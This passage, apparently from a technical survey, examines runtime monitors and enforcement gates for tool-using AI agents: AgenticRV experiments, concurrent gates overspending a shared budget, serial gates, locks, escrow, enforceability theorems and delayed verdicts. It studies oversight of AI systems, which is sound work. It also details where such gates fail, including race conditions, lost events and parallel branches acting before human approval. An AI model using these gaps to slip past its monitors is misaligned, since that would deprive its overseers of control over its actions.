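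Condition 4 is a problem when messages have no maximum delay, because a monitor that hasn't responded may just be slow. AgenticRV lets the designer choose whether the gate releases or blocks the action after a time limit. Releasing it can let a violation through, while blocking it refuses harmless work whenever the network is slow. If an event gets lost on its way to a monitor, AgenticRV marks that monitor as out of sync so that the gate doesn't rely on its outdated state without warning.

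### Experiments with AgenticRV

Ferrando tested two monitors together, using scripted actions in place of a language model. The timing monitor required an approval within the last six steps and a checkpoint within the last three before any repair, and it rejected reports marked as secret. The report monitor read each report's text and destination. The scripts contained 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe:

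| Active monitors | Unsafe requests that ran | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Timing monitor | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Report monitor | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Both | 0 of 6 | 0 of 28 |

When used alone, the timing monitor missed a report sent to an unapproved destination and a secret report with the wrong label. The report monitor missed a repair made without approval and another made with an outdated approval. After blocking a request, the gate allowed later requests that followed the rules.

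In another experiment, the approval took place in LangGraph and the agent sent its report through MCP. Six of the eight reporting requests were unsafe. The gate decided all eight correctly when it received both kinds of event along with the incident numbers. Without the incident numbers, it released one unsafe report because it counted an approval for one incident as approval for another. When the timing monitor received only MCP events, it had no record of any approval, so the gate blocked both legitimate reports.

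The delay was small. A tool call took 0.30 ms through the gate with no monitor, 0.57 ms with one monitor and 1.17 ms with eight. But these monitors responded immediately, and a monitor that consults a language model could take seconds.

The tests show that the parts work together on cases chosen for that purpose, but they don't measure how often real agents would cause violations. All effects occurred one at a time, and a central event layer delivered events to each monitor in order. Ferrando therefore did not test what happens when agents act at the same time and condition 2 fails.

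### Two gates and one budget

Suppose a group of agents may spend up to 100 dollars and has already spent 60. Two agents each propose a 30-dollar purchase, and each has its own gate. Both gates read the 60-dollar total at the same moment, calculate that the purchase would bring it to 90, and approve. Together, the two purchases bring the total to 120 dollars.

Both gates had an accurate record when they decided. The error arose because the record changed between the check and the purchase. Waiting for an action's complete causal past, as FORGE does, wouldn't help because neither purchase is in the other's causal past. A perfectly ordered log would only show the overspending afterwards. Ferrando notes that concurrent actions need either a check and release combined into one indivisible step or a separate argument for the particular property.

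This race occurs in real software. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected reports of agents overspending and found the race in 11 of them. Khan then reproduced it with three agents that shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Every agent checked the budget before calling a language model and recorded the call's cost of 23 units afterwards. In all 30 trials, all three agents passed the check and together spent 69 units.

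The overspending can grow with the number of agents. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents, each with a limit of $50,000 per order, for a company that could tolerate $250,000 of exposure to losses. A price alert then gave all the agents a reason to buy at once. The gates checked each agent separately and approved every purchase, and exposure reached 2.4 times the company's limit on average. With a thousand agents, it reached 48 times the limit.

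Telling agents their combined total is not enough to keep them within a shared limit. In another of Heng's experiments, teams of three agents shared a limit of 20 commands. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five runs. Teams that could read the current count used far fewer commands but still exceeded the limit in four of five runs. When the program refused the 21st command, no team exceeded the limit.

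### A serial gate, a lock or divided rights

**A single serial gate** handles all requests one at a time. It approves the first purchase to arrive, bringing the total to 90 dollars, and refuses the other. It never refuses a purchase that the remaining budget could cover, but no agent can spend anything while the gate is down or unreachable.

The gate can reserve an action's highest possible cost before releasing it and correct the amount later. If the gate instead waited for every payment to finish, one slow payment would hold up all the agents. *Agent libOS* distinguishes this reservation from a preliminary check, which rejects an action that exceeds the remaining budget but sets no money aside. Two preliminary checks can therefore both pass, as in the example, even when the budget can't cover both actions.

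Mohammadi's reservation-based shared ledger kept exposure within the limit in all 300 simulated runs. But it admitted only 14% of the purchases prompted by the alert, and once those had used up the budget, it also refused ordinary purchases until the next period. A reservation took about 2.6 µs in one machine's memory. A real ledger would also have to save each reservation to disk and, if it ran on several machines, coordinate them.

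The ledger's reliability depends on its estimates. When Mohammadi halved the charge for each purchase, real exposure exceeded the limit in 32% of runs, although the ledger showed nothing wrong. Estimates that are too high cause unnecessary refusals, but these are easy to notice.

**A lock** lets the agents keep separate gates. Each gate obtains the lock before reading the balance and releases it only after recording a reservation. In Khan's test, this prevented overspending in all 30 trials, but only one of the three agents got to make its call. Each had to reserve 31 units, and two reservations would have totaled 62, which was over the budget. The budget could have covered two calls, since together they would have used only 46 units. An agent that tried again after the first call finished would have found 37 units left, enough for its reservation.

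Each action now requires a message to obtain the lock. As with the lock on test results, if a gate crashes while holding the lock, the other gates must wait until the lock expires. The program that stores the balance must also reject reservations made under an expired lock, because a gate that was slow rather than crashed may still try to make one.

**Escrow** divides the spending rights in advance. Of the 40 dollars left, each gate might receive 20. A gate then needs only the total of its own spending, which it always has. If no gate exceeds its share, and the shares add up to 40 dollars, the total can't exceed 100 dollars in any order of events. Like the arguments Ferrando mentions, this one is specific to a particular property. It works because each gate can check its own share without information about the other agents.

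The drawback is that both gates now refuse a 30-dollar purchase, although the budget could pay for one. The same happened in Khan's test when three agents split 60 units equally. Each had 20, which was less than the required reservation, so none could make its call. With 100 units, each had 33, and all three calls went ahead.

Gates can reduce such refusals by transferring rights. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) describes a shared counter that does this. In its example, one copy of the database has 30 rights, passes 10 to each of two others and uses 5, so it has 5 left. In the budget example, one gate could pass 10 dollars to the other, which could then approve its purchase. Only those two gates need to be in contact. As *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types (CRDTs)* (2018) explains, a copy that has used up its rights must refuse or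 get more from a copy that still has some.

| Repair | Result for the two purchases | Cost of each action | If an agent loses contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial gate | One goes ahead; total 90 dollars | A message to the gate and a wait | The agent can't spend |
| Lock | One goes ahead; total 90 dollars | A message to obtain the lock and a wait | The agent can't spend, and if it holds the lock, nobody can |
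| Escrow, 20 dollars each | Neither goes ahead without a transfer | No message within the agent's share | The agent can still spend its share |

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, prove that agents can keep spending while cut off only if they received exclusive shares of the budget beforehand. Suppose two gates that approve purchases may both use the last 30 dollars, and they lose contact. Neither gate can detect whether the other has spent the money. If each approves a purchase whenever it has no news of the other's spending, both may spend the same 30 dollars. They can avoid this only if at most one has the right to spend the money.

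The choice of shares therefore matters. *Agent Contracts* (2026) suggests equal shares when the difficulty of the tasks is unknown, shares in proportion to difficulty when it is known, or shares that the agents request from a coordinator. It typically keeps 10% to 15% in reserve and returns unused money to a common pool. The program also has to subtract every share it hands out. *Concordat* (2026), a framework for agents, does this, but an early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by giving another agent a negative share.

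In Heng's experiment with 20 commands, fixed shares of 14 and 6 prevented overspending in all five runs. Escrow is less useful for a right that can't be divided, such as write access to a database that only one agent may hold at a time. Passing that right to another agent amounts to using a lock. For agents that already depend on a single harness, a serial gate is probably the best choice because it refuses the fewest actions and adds little delay.

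### Payments with an unknown outcome

All three repairs fail if a program returns reserved money too early. In Zhu and Wang's example, two workers are each allowed to make one payment. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends a payment too, but the reply gets lost. After a time limit, the controlling program treats A as failed and gives A's permission to B, which makes another payment. Then A's original payment goes through, so the workers have made three payments with permission for two.

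A payment that times out has not necessarily failed, so Zhu and Wang keep the money reserved until there is reliable evidence that the payment either took place or never will. If there is none, the program permanently writes off the amount, which may make part of the budget unavailable even though nobody spent it.

### Which properties a gate can enforce

Some properties are monitorable but not enforceable. In 2000, Schneider modelled a gate as a security automaton, which reads a program's steps and stops the program before any step the policy forbids. Such an automaton can enforce only safety properties. The property "the tests eventually finish" is monitorable, but a gate can't enforce it because blocking actions can't make the tests finish.

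Edit automata, which Ligatti, Bauer and Walker introduced, can do more because they can hold actions back and insert them later. For the rule "a confirmation eventually follows every payment", an edit automaton holds the payment until the confirmation arrives and then releases both. Ray (2026) shows in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a gate for tool-using agents can't do this, because it must release or refuse each action when the agent proposes it. The confirmation may never come if the gate releases the payment, but refusing the payment may disrupt a run in which the confirmation would have followed.

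Ray requires an effective gate to prevent every violation and never interfere with a run that follows the rules. A gate can do this for a safety property exactly when the effects so far and the facts available to the gate are enough to determine whether the next action would complete a violation. Spending limits and the rule "send nothing after the user revokes access" both meet this condition. The theorem doesn't cover the two gates in the budget example, because neither bases its decisions on all the completed effects.

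To prevent a violation, a gate must also control the step that completes it. Ray credits Basin and colleagues with separating actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe. "Every alert gets an answer within ten minutes" is a safety property, but a gate cannot enforce it because the violation is completed by the passing of time, which the gate cannot stop.

The theorem assumes the facts are correct. If a classifier has to judge whether an email contains personal data, the gate can miss fewer violations only by blocking more harmless emails. In one of Ray's tests, a setting that missed 1% of harmful instructions blocked 78% of harmless ones.

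The risks from several uncertain facts can also add up, as with the two purchases. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, give the example of two messages, one with a 45% chance of referring to a confidential company matter and the other with a 25% chance. If the gate considers each message separately and blocks at 50%, both pass. But the chance that at least one refers to the matter could be as high as 70%. Their monitor calculates an upper limit on the combined risk that holds however the facts are correlated. This avoids underestimating the risk, provided the individual probabilities are right, but it can block harmless actions more often.

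Blocking can also change what an agent does next. Ray ran 389 attacked tasks with and without a gate. In 34 of them, the attack succeeded only without the gate, but in five it succeeded only with the gate. Logs from a pipeline without a gate are therefore not enough to fully predict how it will behave with one.

### What a late verdict can still do

A monitor whose verdict arrives after the action can still alert someone who can repair the damage. Heng tested this with customer-service agents for a phone company. In some tasks, another process silently reversed a change the agent had already made. When checks ran only at the time of each call, the agents treated the job as done and scored an average of 0.07 out of 1. When a monitor detected the reversal and sent a single notice, the agents made the change again in all 15 runs and scored 1.

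A late verdict can also pause the pipeline, but the pause stops only actions that have not yet taken effect. Mohammadi simulated a circuit breaker that stopped all purchases once observed losses reached a limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when they were observed immediately, and reached 2.2 times the limit when observation was delayed by as long as the rush of purchases lasted.

A pause also has to reach every branch of the pipeline. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) examined five frameworks with built-in approval gates, including LangGraph. In all of them, an action in one branch could take effect while a parallel branch waited for a person's approval, so a rejection could come too late. An external gate prevented this by holding every action until the person decided.

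Finally, the system can **compensate** by cancelling an order or refunding a payment. If the two purchases have brought the total to 120 dollars, cancelling one brings it back to 90, provided the seller agrees. Zhu and Wang consider compensation weaker than prevention for payments, messages and disclosures that nobody can reverse. An overseer can therefore let agents act first and check later when an action can be reliably undone, and reserve gates for actions that can't.
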